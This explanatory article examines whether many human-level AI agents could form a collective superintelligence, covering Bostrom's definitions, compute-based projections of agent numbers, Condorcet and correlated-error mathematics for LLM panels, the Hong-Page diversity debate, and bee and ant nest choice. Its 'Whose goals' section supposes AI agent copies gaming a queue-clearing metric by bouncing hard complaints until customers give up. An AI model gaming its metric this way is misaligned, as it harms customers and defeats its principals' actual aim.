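# Collective superintelligence: could many human-level AI agents outperform any individual, and whose goals would they serve?

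## What a collective superintelligence would be

A collective superintelligence is a system of many lesser minds whose overall performance, across many general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term this way in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Nobody has built one, but the idea has become more practical since AI companies began to put large numbers of AI systems to work on one problem, as in a 10,000-agent run on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. *Towards Collective Superintelligence* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024) and *Collective Superintelligence* (Rosenberg, 2025) also apply the term to large groups of people who deliberate online while software carries points from one conversation to the next.

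### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom loosely defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in many general fields, and he divided it into three forms by the source of its advantage. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. A collective superintelligence gets its advantage from the number of its members and the way they work together. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person, and the quality of its intelligence is at least as far above that of people as people's is above that of chimpanzees or dolphins.

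The three forms suit different work. *Superintelligence 5*, the guide that an online reading group used for Bostrom's chapter, illustrates this with finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching side by side would finish only a little sooner than one, unless they found a clever way to complement each other. Speed helps with any long chain of steps in which each depends on the last. Numbers help when a group can divide a problem into parts, work on them at the same time and check each one separately, or when the problem calls for many kinds of skill. Bostrom thought quality superintelligence would be the most capable form, since some problems may not divide into parts that lesser minds could solve, just as an office full of hack writers would probably not produce *In Search of Lost Time*.

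Over a longer period these differences matter less, because any of the three forms could develop the technology for the other two. A collective could also improve its internal communication until it worked as a single mind, and Bostrom would then count it as a quality superintelligence.

To show what numbers alone might do, Bostrom imagined a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's calibre appears once in every 10 billion people, that planet has 700,000 of them alive at once, and Bostrom expected new ideas to arrive there very quickly. A commenter in the discussion under *Superintelligence 5* disputed this, having counted significant advances in four published lists and found that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, roughly as much as the number of scientists probably rose.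 On that reading, science cannot absorb what its extra workers produce, and organisation limits progress more than headcount does. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries, and one doubted that cutting science back to its size in the 1700s would leave its pace unchanged. The counts fit both explanations, but they show that it is unsafe to infer a group's output from its size.

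### How high the bar is

Researchers at Google DeepMind have since explicitly defined superintelligence by comparison with organisations. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for one that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As a rough threshold, an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it should need at most a tenth of the time. The limit to 2010 technology matters because, with later technology, the experts might spend the decade building an ASI and then give it the problem.

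Bostrom likewise set the threshold at the performance level of the early twenty-first century. World population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, so present-day humanity already comes close to a collective superintelligence by Pleistocene standards.

A collective superintelligence is by definition a group, but an ASI need not be. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an ASI might consist of millions of running instances. They list groups of agents as one of four routes to ASI, alongside larger models, new kinds of algorithm and AI that improves AI. Both definitions require a comparison with the best that organised people can do, a much harder test than groups usually face.

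A group can beat its average member, its best member, or every existing organisation, and these are very different achievements. Rosenberg and colleagues gave 35 people a standard intelligence test in which the test-taker picks the missing piece of a visual pattern. Working alone, they averaged 45.7% correct. Other groups of about 35 answered the questions together in subgroups of five, linked by AI programs that relayed arguments between them, and averaged 80.5%. The groups clearly beat the average individual. They also scored higher than any of the 35 people who had worked alone, which suggests that they beat their own best members too, although the people in the groups never took the test by themselves. The result doesn't show whether such groups could beat existing organisations, because even a perfect score on pattern puzzles would show ability in only one narrow field.

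Most of the evidence on collective intelligence concerns groups that beat their best member working alone. Ordinary firms do this daily, since no single engineer could build a spacecraft. Under Bostrom's 2014 definition, a collective superintelligence must vastly outperform every existing organisation across many general domains. His earlier essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation. The 2014 definition doesn't require a unified intellect, so a loose group of minds can qualify if it performs well enough.

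### Agents and copies

The members that matter most here are AI agents. An agent is an AI model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running code, searching the web, editing files or sending messages, and that looks at each result to decide on the next step. Calling an agent "human-level" simplifies a lot. Genewein and colleagues note that current models are already superhuman in many respects but lack a person's generality, so a group of them is also uneven in its strengths.

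Many agents can run on one trained model, which makes them copies of each other. They share the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds to any input, but they do not share instructions, memory or task. One copy may be told to write a program and another to look for faults in it. Each sees only its own record of the work so far, unless someone arranges for them to exchange notes. Copies can therefore know different things at a given moment, though they are more alike in ability and habits of thought than any two people.

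Copying is cheap because the expensive step, training, happens only once. A data centre can load the weights into its chips and serve many agents from them at the same time, keeping a separate record for each. An extra agent costs only its share of that running capacity. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI systems, measures this capacity in agents per megawatt. It replays the sessions of real coding agents to find how many a system can run at once while meeting speed targets. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, an October 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI, put the cost of an hour's worth of debugging at $1 to $10 for GPT-5 and $50 to $100 for a software engineer.

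An operator can also save an agent halfway through a project and start a thousand copies from that point, each with everything the original had learned. Genewein and colleagues compare this with the growth of human research. Keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers today as in the 1970s, and each of them took years to train. A company with artificial researchers could multiply their number by 20 within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing new ones.

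### The projection of ten billion

How many copies could there be? Genewein and colleagues answer in terms of effective compute, which combines the amount of computing hardware with the efficiency of the software that runs on it. They multiply three yearly growth rates from the past decade. Computing power per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year and spending on hardware about 2.5-fold. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three. The product is

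1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which they round down to 10. Ten years of tenfold growth gives 10¹⁰, or ten billion. For every agent that someone can run today, there could then be more agents than there are people.

The figure depends on several assumptions:

- All three trends continue for another decade, including the growth in spending.
- Gains in efficiency apply to running models as well as to training them.
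- The agents stay about as demanding as today's. If useful work comes to need much larger models, each agent uses up more of the new capacity.
- The capacity goes to running agents. Companies might instead spend much of it on AI research or on simulations that generate training data.

Genewein and colleagues consider the spending trend open to doubt, so they also make a projection without it. Improvements in hardware and algorithms alone would cut the cost of a fixed workload at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in ten years. A job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten.

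Recent measurements suggest that the tenfold rate assumes hardware growth that is too fast. The first two rates together imply that raw computing power grows 3.75-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* puts the growth of total capacity at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in one year, while raw computing power rose 2.6-fold. Ten years of 4.6-fold growth would multiply the capacity to run agents by about four million. This measure of capacity probably misses part of the gain from smaller models trained to do a larger model's work. The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen faster, by 5- to 13-fold a year in the estimates that Genewein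 and colleagues cite, though some of that fall comes from price competition.

The large gap between four million and ten billion makes little difference to the conclusion about numbers. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI alone had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate divides the amount of text OpenAI's models could process in a day by the amount needed for a person's day of work, and it covers only tasks the models could already do. Starting from 7 million, the number of digital workers would match the world's population in about three years if it grew tenfold a year, or about five years if it grew fourfold a year. Ten years of tenfold annual growth would give nearly nine million workers for every person alive. Nobody would have work for so many, and much of the computing power would surely go to other uses,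 such as larger models.

So a very large population of agents is plausible even on cautious assumptions, but the projection doesn't cover what they could do together. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would amount to superintelligence. They also say that how much near-identical copies can gain from working together is an open research question, since much of the advantage of human groups comes from differences between their members.

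### Whose goals

Bostrom pointed out that a collective superintelligence, as defined, need not be wise or good for anyone. An organisation could run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, yet neglect the precautions needed to avoid destroying itself. We can therefore infer little about what a group will do from evidence that it is capable.

The goals of a group's members, the goals of their principals and the group-level aim can differ from one another. An AI agent's goal, as the word is used here, is the outcome its choices steer towards. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The group-level aim is the outcome that the group's behaviour reliably brings about. Suppose a company sets a thousand copies of an AI agent to handle customer complaints and scores each copy by how quickly complaints leave its queue. Each copy steers towards an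 empty queue, while the company wants satisfied customers. If the copies pass difficult cases to one another until the customers give up, the group reliably produces abandoned complaints, which neither the copies nor the company sought.

An agent is aligned when it behaves as its principals and its developer's published rules intend. A group can be aligned in the same sense, but having aligned members does not guarantee it. Some groups behave so coherently that they are best understood as agents with goals of their own. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue that developers cannot ensure safety just by building well-behaved models one at a time, because safety will also depend on the world the agents share.

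Opinion is divided on how much more capable AI agents would become by working together. Giansiracusa (2026), in *AI Colonies Are Coming*, places the frontier of AI in what a colony of models can accomplish together. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, expect that general intelligence may arrive through societies of agents whose joint capacities exceed those of any one model. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains.

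## When many pooled judgments beat one

The simplest way for a group to outperform its members is to pool their judgments. Each member answers the same question alone, and someone counts the votes or averages the estimates. How much this helps depends on how accurate the members are and how often they make the same mistakes. The mathematics is old, but most measurements of how often AI models share mistakes date from 2025 and 2026.

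### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result in 1785. Suppose a group votes between two answers, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability p of choosing correctly, and the voters' errors are independent, so knowing that one voter is wrong doesn't help you predict whether the others are. If p is above one half, a larger group is more likely to have a correct majority, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

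Take three voters who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, since any of the three could be the one who errs. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. For any odd number n of voters, the same method gives

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

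where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. The table shows how often the majority is right.

| Voters | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

If voters are wrong more often than right, adding more of them makes the majority worse, and the best jury is a single voter. A tempting wrong answer can easily put a whole population in this position. With three or more options, adding voters still helps even if each is right less than half the time, as long as each is more likely to pick the right answer than any particular wrong one.

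Real groups usually violate the assumption of independence. People influence one another, and even people who never meet may have learned from the same sources.

### Averaging estimates

A similar result covers numerical estimates, and it needs no assumption about independence. Call the true value t, the estimates x₁ to xₙ and their average m. Each estimate's error is its distance from the average plus the average's distance from the truth:

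xᵢ − t = (xᵢ − m) + (m − t).

Squaring both sides gives

(xᵢ − t)² = (xᵢ − m)² + 2(xᵢ − m)(m − t) + (m − t)².

Now average this over all the estimates. The middle term disappears, because the distances above and below the average cancel out. Rearranging what remains gives

(m − t)² = average of (xᵢ − t)² − average of (xᵢ − m)².

The squared error of the average estimate equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus their variance. The social scientist Scott Page (2021) teaches this as the diversity prediction theorem, using the variance to measure a crowd's diversity.

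Suppose three people guess the weight of a 100 kg crate at 80, 110 and 125 kg. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. Their mean guess is 105 kg, and the variance around it is (625 + 25 + 400)/3 = 350. The squared error of the mean guess is the average squared error minus the variance, 375 − 350 = 25, which is lower than the best guesser's 100.

Guesses of 110, 120 and 130 kg give a different result. The average squared error is about 467 and the variance is about 67, so the squared error of the group's mean is 400, much worse than the best guesser's 100. All three people guessed too high, so averaging could not cancel their errors. The theorem guarantees only that the mean does at least as well as the typical member. It also doesn't show that diversity is valuable in itself. A wild guess increases both the variance and the average squared error, and the group gains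 only if the guess pulls the mean towards the truth. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticises the use of the theorem in arguments for diversity and stresses that ability matters in it as well.

### What correlated errors cost

Suppose each of n estimates has an error with variance σ², and each pair of errors has correlation r. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. The error of the average then has variance

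(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

If the errors are independent, r is 0 and the variance falls to σ²/n, which shrinks towards zero as the group grows. If r is positive, the n estimates are only as good as some smaller number of independent ones. Setting the expression equal to σ² divided by that smaller number gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The statistician Leslie Kish gave the formula in a 1965 textbook on surveys. The effective number never exceeds 1/r, however large n becomes. With r = 0.3, ten copies of an AI model are equivalent to 2.7 independent judges, a hundred to 3.26 and a million to 3.33, so nearly all the benefit of pooling comes from the first few copies.

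Votes have a similar limit. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) models each vote as the result of a hidden score that combines a factor common to all voters with random noise specific to each voter. If each voter is right 60% of the time and the scores have a correlation of 0.3, the formula limits the group's accuracy to about 68%, however many voters there are. Eleven independent voters with the same individual accuracy would reach 75%.

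Correlation also makes agreement less informative. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they err independently, all 14 are wrong together about once in twenty million questions. In simulations with a correlation of 0.2, this happened about once in 2,000 questions. With a correlation of 0.5, it happened about once in 66.

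### How often language models make the same mistakes

Most AI agents run on large language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared these models' wrong answers on multiple-choice tests. In one dataset of 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Using better models may therefore not make their errors more independent.

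In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli (2026) applied Kish's formula to nine models from seven developers. In the main test, each model judged whether the first sentence in a pair implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. The test used 1,000 pairs, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that figure above 2.6. The panel was right on 72% of the pairs, but it would have been right on about 94% if the models had made errors at the same individual rates but independently. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

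Rewording the question or making the output more random hardly changed this. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Ambiguous questions explain only part of the correlation, since the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the main test and two similar ones. That comparison is rough because the human estimate uses labels drawn at random from the pooled answers, which treats the annotators as interchangeable.

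Larger panels do little better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on the same three kinds of test and found that together they were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes. Models may be even more alike in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. At 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

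A panel of judges whose errors are correlated can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 AI judges to check product data for online shops. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so the 21 judges were worth only 2.6 independent votes. Together they still outperformed each individual judge.

Other panels have not always done this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) pooled the answers of 15 models to legal questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tested groups of five models, selected for diversity, on ten benchmarks. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model in three ways to classify speakers in recordings of council meetings, varying the examples and context it received. The table compares these votes with the three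 in Kohli's study.

| Task | Voters | Group vote | Best single voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main test | 9 models | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second source | 9 models | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 models | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 models | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Ten benchmarks | 5 models | 78.1% | 84.7% |
| Council speakers | 1 model, used in 3 ways | 87.7% | 86.7% |

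The vote loses to a strong model when weaker ones make the same mistakes and outvote it. It can still comfortably beat the average member, which scored 65.5% on the ten benchmarks. A vote also doesn't require anyone to know in advance which member is best.

On the legal questions, models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, but at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. A group that could recognise a correct answer would therefore do far better than one that voted, though it would still fail on questions that every member got wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this limit with 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, so no method of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8%. That shared failure rate was more than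 twice what the correlations between pairs of models would predict.

Adding more copies of one model helps little when they all do the same thing. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found diminishing returns as groups of identical agents grew. Two agents that differed in both model and assigned persona outperformed 16 identical ones, whether the agents voted or debated.

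Copies can help more when the task involves searching as well as judging. *AgentFugue* (2026) tested one to eight copies of a model on 100 difficult web-research questions, with a shared hub for their findings. Each copy's accuracy rose as copies were added, up to about five. The copies kept following different paths, and combining their answers worked better with more copies under every rule tested. Kish's formula treats the correlation as fixed, but copies that gather different evidence can lower it.

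### Can diversity beat ability?

Lu Hong and Scott Page made a stronger claim for diversity in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They studied groups whose members build on each other's solutions, and found that a team picked at random from a varied pool outperformed a team of the best individuals. In *Making the Difference*, Page attributes such results to superadditivity, meaning that combined tools can achieve more than the sum of what each achieves alone.

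*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) repeats the simulation behind the claim. The simulation uses a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random height from 1 to 100, and higher points are better solutions. A solver is a list of three different numbers from 1 to 12, so there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible solvers. For example, the solver (12, 4, 5) looks 12 steps to the right and moves there if that point is higher. It does the same with 4 steps, then 5, then 12 again, and stops when none of the three reaches a higher point. A team works as a relay, with each solver starting where the last one stopped, until none of them can find a higher point.

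Across 1,000 landscapes, a team of nine random solvers reached an average height of 94.82, and a team of the nine best individuals reached 92.53. The random team won on 97.6% of the landscapes. The best individuals did worse as a team because they were so similar. On one landscape, all nine of their lists included both 4 and 12, and together the lists used only five of the twelve numbers.

Hong and Page supported the simulation with a theorem. It assumes that every solver sometimes gets stuck, that another solver can always make progress from there, and that one solver is the best individually. Under these assumptions, a team with at least one solver of every kind always finds the best solution, while a team of copies of the best solver gets stuck wherever a single copy would.

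In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both the theorem and the simulation. She gave a counterexample in which solvers pass back and forth between two points of equal height and never reach the top. Requiring every point to have a different height repairs the theorem, but she thought the repaired version did little more than restate its assumptions.

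She also objected that the proof relies on clones. Suppose there are six kinds of solver. A team of fifty picked at random, with repeats allowed, will very probably include all six. If we instead pick 10,000 at random and keep the best fifty, we will almost certainly get fifty copies of the best solver. The theorem shows that the mixed team outperforms the fifty copies, but employers don't have to choose between teams like these.

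An operator of AI agents faces roughly this choice, since running fifty copies of the best model is easy. But the theorem fits AI poorly because it assumes that extra copies add nothing. Copies of a language model can divide the work, and they often give different answers to the same question.

Thompson explained the simulation's result by arguing that randomness often improves algorithms, whether or not it brings diversity. She built teams with the highest possible diversity by Hong and Page's own measure, and they did worse than typical random teams. Grim and colleagues blamed the measure, which compares lists position by position, so (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) count as completely different even though they contain the same numbers. They built teams that covered as many of the available numbers as possible, and these clearly beat the random ones. This is a good reply to Thompson's point about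 randomness, but the theorem is still trivial.

Grim and colleagues found a different weakness, which is that success on one random landscape doesn't predict success on the next, so the "best" solvers are just lucky. When they smoothed the landscapes by giving neighbouring points similar heights, skill carried over better between problems. Beyond a certain smoothness, teams of the best individuals narrowly beat random teams. Random teams did better again when solvers could use a wider range of numbers.

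Another replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concluded that Hong and Page's models provide no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* revises the assumptions and derives the opposite theorem, that ability trumps diversity. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson's more modest reading, that the best team need not consist of the best individuals, survives these criticisms. According to *The Diversity Gap*, studies of people sometimes show a benefit from diversity, often show none and occasionally show harm.

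### The case for mixed groups of AI agents

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026), the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo argue that AI developers hoping for scientific breakthroughs should build groups of models that reason differently, instead of a single supremely capable model. Such a group would search more widely, because an idea that misleads one model might not mislead another. It would also be slower to abandon unpopular ideas. Most researchers once blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, and the few who kept studying bacteria turned out to be right. Some members could take risks while others checked the evidence, and any one researcher would find it hard to do both. Diversity also causes friction and slows coordination in human teams, but Singer and Garzino Demo expect these problems to be small for AI.

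An operator can make copies of one model differ by adding randomness to their output or by assigning them roles, such as economist and political theorist. Singer and Garzino Demo see value in both. But any gap in the model's training data affects every copy, including one assigned to criticise the others, so they also want models with different training data and internal designs. They suggest separate teams of agents that review each other's finished work, because a cautious coordinator might reject an unusual idea too early.

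They rely partly on Hong and Page, whom they credit with proving that diverse groups can be expected to outperform experts on sufficiently hard problems. The proof does not support a claim that general. Singer himself co-authored a warning with Grim against using the result as a general argument for diversity over expertise.

Measurements on AI models are a better guide and give the proposal some support. Chen found that when models were about equally good, a mixed group outperformed one that combined repeated answers from a single model. But mixed groups rarely beat the best single model unless they had some way to tell which model to trust on each question. Buying models from different companies may not provide much diversity. In Kohli's panel, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors consisted of models from different developers. Singer and Garzino Demo have deeper differences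 in mind, such as systems that combine neural networks with symbolic logic, and panels of ordinary language models can't show how much those would help.

Li and colleagues came closest to testing diversity against ability directly. They started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two strong but redundant members with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. The new panel was more accurate in all eight comparisons, but only by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and finding the right replacements required knowing the correct answers.

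## How animal and human groups decide together

Members of a bee swarm or a committee influence one another while they are still making up their minds, because a swarm has nobody to count votes and a committee usually talks before it decides. Condorcet's voters, by contrast, never meet, and someone else counts their votes. Experiments with bees, ants and people show that contact between members sometimes corrects individual errors and sometimes spreads them.

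### How a honeybee swarm chooses a home

In late spring or early summer, a strong honeybee colony divides. The queen leaves with about half of the workers, and up to 10,000 bees hang in a cluster from a branch while they look for a new home, usually a hollow tree. The biologists Thomas Seeley and Kirk Visscher and the engineer Kevin Passino explained how the swarm chooses in *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms*, a 2006 article for American Scientist. A few hundred scouts search independently and find a dozen or more possible sites, while the other bees stay still to save energy. The best sites have over 20 litres of space and a small entrance several metres above the ground.

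A scout that finds an acceptable site flies back and performs a waggle dance on the surface of the cluster. She runs forward while shaking her abdomen, circles back to the start and repeats the circuit. The angle of the run indicates the site's direction, and the length of the run indicates its distance. The better she judges the site, the more circuits she dances, and longer dances send more scouts to look at it. After her first visit to an excellent site, a scout may dance 100 circuits or more, compared with about a dozen for a mediocre one.

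These recruits inspect the site themselves and dance for it only if they judge it worthwhile. This is the swarm's main protection against copied mistakes. If one scout overrates a small, damp hole, some bees will visit it because of her dance, but few will return and dance for it. Most scouts that visit any site visit only one, according to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams*. The swarm therefore compares sites through a contest for recruits, even though hardly any of the bees have compared sites themselves.

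A scout keeps returning to her site, and after each visit she dances about 15 fewer circuits than the time before, until she stops. In an example from Seeley, Visscher and Passino, a scout that starts with 90 circuits dances 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 in all, while one that starts with 30 dances 30 + 15 = 45. A threefold difference in the first dance becomes a sevenfold difference in total. A first dance of c circuits leads to a total of about c(c + 15)/30, which grows roughly with the square of c. Recruits then recruit others, which widens the gap further.

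The decay also prevents an early favourite from holding its lead just because its first supporters keep dancing. About 80% of the time, a bee that finishes dancing for one site stops dancing, so each site constantly needs new supporters who have seen it for themselves. As the best site attracts most of the uncommitted scouts, the others lose supporters faster than they gain them.

### Stop signals and deadlock

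Scouts also interrupt their rivals. A scout gives a stop signal by butting her head against a dancer and vibrating briefly. One signal rarely ends a dance, but several make the dancer more likely to quit. Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2011), in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, tested who sends these signals to whom. They took two swarms, one at a time, to an island with no natural nesting holes and offered each two identical nest boxes. They painted scouts pink at one box and yellow at the other.

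While the swarms were still choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts marked with the other box's colour and 24 from scouts marked with their own. After the swarms had chosen, the numbers were 185 and 210, about what we would expect if scouts signalled dancers regardless of which box they supported. By then the signals were ending all the dancing, which helps bring every scout back to the cluster before the flight. In two other swarms with only one box to consider, 26% of dancers received stop signals during the choice, compared with 66% when there were two boxes.

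Seeley and colleagues used a mathematical model to work out what the signals achieve. In simplified form, let A and B be the shares of scouts committed to two equally good sites, and let U be the share committed to neither. Support for the first site changes at the rate

fU + kAU − qA − sAB.

Scouts find the site on their own (f), dancers recruit others to it (k), supporters give up (q), and rivals stop them dancing (s). The equation for the second site is the same with A and B exchanged. Subtracting one from the other gives the rate at which a lead changes:

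(A − B) × (kU − q).

A small lead therefore grows only if kU is greater than q, meaning that supporters recruit others faster than they give up. Suppose the sites are tied, with a share x of the scouts each, and the numbers are steady. Setting the first equation to zero then gives

kU − q = (sx² − fU)/x.

The tie breaks only if stop signals remove supporters from each site faster than scouts find it on their own (sx² > fU). The removed scouts become available again, and the site with slightly more dancers recruits more of them.

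Below that threshold, the swarm in the model stays evenly split forever. Above it, the swarm settles on one of the two sites at random, which is fine when they are equally good. If one site is better by a large enough margin, the swarm settles on that one. Seeley and colleagues found that stop signals sent indiscriminately to all dancers would not break a tie between equal sites, so it matters that scouts mostly target dancers advertising the other site.

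### When the swarm stops deciding

Near the end of a search, scouts usually all dance for the same site. In one swarm in July 1997, scouts advertised 11 sites during 16 hours of dancing spread over three days, and in the last few hours they danced for only one. But Seeley, Visscher and Passino found that swarms don't wait for agreement before taking off. When they offered swarms two identical, excellent boxes, the swarms routinely took off while scouts were still dancing strongly for both.

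The swarms began to prepare for flight when 15 or more scouts were at one box at the same time. Scouts spend most of their time back at the cluster, so about 150 were visiting the box in total. To test whether this quorum triggers the move, the researchers put five identical boxes close together so that the scouts would spread out among them. Four swarms took 442 minutes on average to take off, compared with 196 minutes with one box. The location was just as attractive in both cases, but with five boxes it took much longer for enough scouts to gather at any one of them.

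Once the scouts reach a quorum, they return to the cluster and make a high-pitched piping sound, which prompts the other bees to warm their flight muscles. Warming up usually takes an hour or more, and the remaining disagreement normally disappears in that time. If it doesn't, the swarm takes off but can't fly away together, so it has to settle again and continue choosing.

The quorum largely determines how the swarm trades speed for accuracy. Seeley, Visscher and Passino simulated swarms with different quorums. Small quorums gave quick decisions that were often wrong, because a few mistaken scouts were enough to form one. Large quorums gave slower, more accurate decisions. The best balance was 15 to 20 bees, close to the 10 to 20 they observed in real swarms. The rate at which dances decay involves a similar compromise. When dances decayed faster than those of real bees, the simulated swarm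 struggled to assemble a quorum anywhere. When they decayed more slowly, quorums often formed at several sites and the swarm split.

To test how well swarms choose, the researchers offered them four mediocre boxes of 15 litres and an excellent one of 40 litres. The swarms chose the excellent box in four of five trials, even though scouts never found it first. Five trials is a small sample, but choosing at random would produce a result this good less than 1% of the time.

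### Ant colonies against single ants

These experiments show that a swarm decides well, but not whether it decides better than one bee would, because a single bee doesn't choose a home for itself. Ants of the genus *Temnothorax* allow the comparison. If an experimenter destroys their nest, a whole colony will choose a new one, and so will a lone worker that has young ants to carry to safety.

An ant colony chooses a nest site in much the same way as a swarm. Ed Yong describes the process in *Madness of Crowds* (2013). A worker that likes a site leads one nestmate there, and if the nestmate likes it too, it leads another. When enough ants are at a site, they stop leading others there one by one and carry the rest of the colony over.

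The biologists Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt first used these ants to study a well-known inconsistency in human choice. When shoppers can't decide between a cheap laptop and a fast one, many will choose the fast one if the store adds a third that costs as much but runs more slowly. This third option, called a decoy, should make no difference. In an earlier experiment, described in Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, 26 colonies split about equally between two nests that were equally good overall. The researchers then added decoys, such as a nest that resembled one of the two but was even brighter inside, which these ants dislike. The decoys had no effect on the colonies. In *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2010) then showed that decoys sway lone ants but not intact colonies.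 Their explanation is that a lone ant must handle all the information itself, whereas a colony divides the work among many ants.

The same explanation fits the results with more options, which Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018) summarise in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*. Lone ants usually picked the better nest when they had one good and one poor nest, but chose almost at random when they had four of each. Colonies chose equally well in both cases, because each ant in a colony assessed only a few of the eight nests.

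Lone ants can outperform colonies, however, when the choice is easy. *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult* (Sasaki, Granovskiy, Mann and colleagues, 2013) tested both with a choice between a dark nest, which the ants prefer, and a nest whose brightness the researchers could adjust. Colonies were more likely to choose the darker nest when the two were almost equally dark, but lone ants did better when one was brightly lit. Lone ants chose correctly about 90% of the time on the easiest choices, while colonies never exceeded about 80%, as Yong reports.

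Positive feedback explains both results. When two nests are nearly alike, a lone ant that visits both can easily misjudge the difference. In a colony, many ants make slightly different judgments, and recruitment amplifies the small advantage of the better nest. When the dark nest is much better than the bright one, a lone ant that visits both finds the choice easy. But if many ants in a colony happen to find the bright nest early, they can reach a quorum without knowing about the dark one, before any ant has recruited for it.

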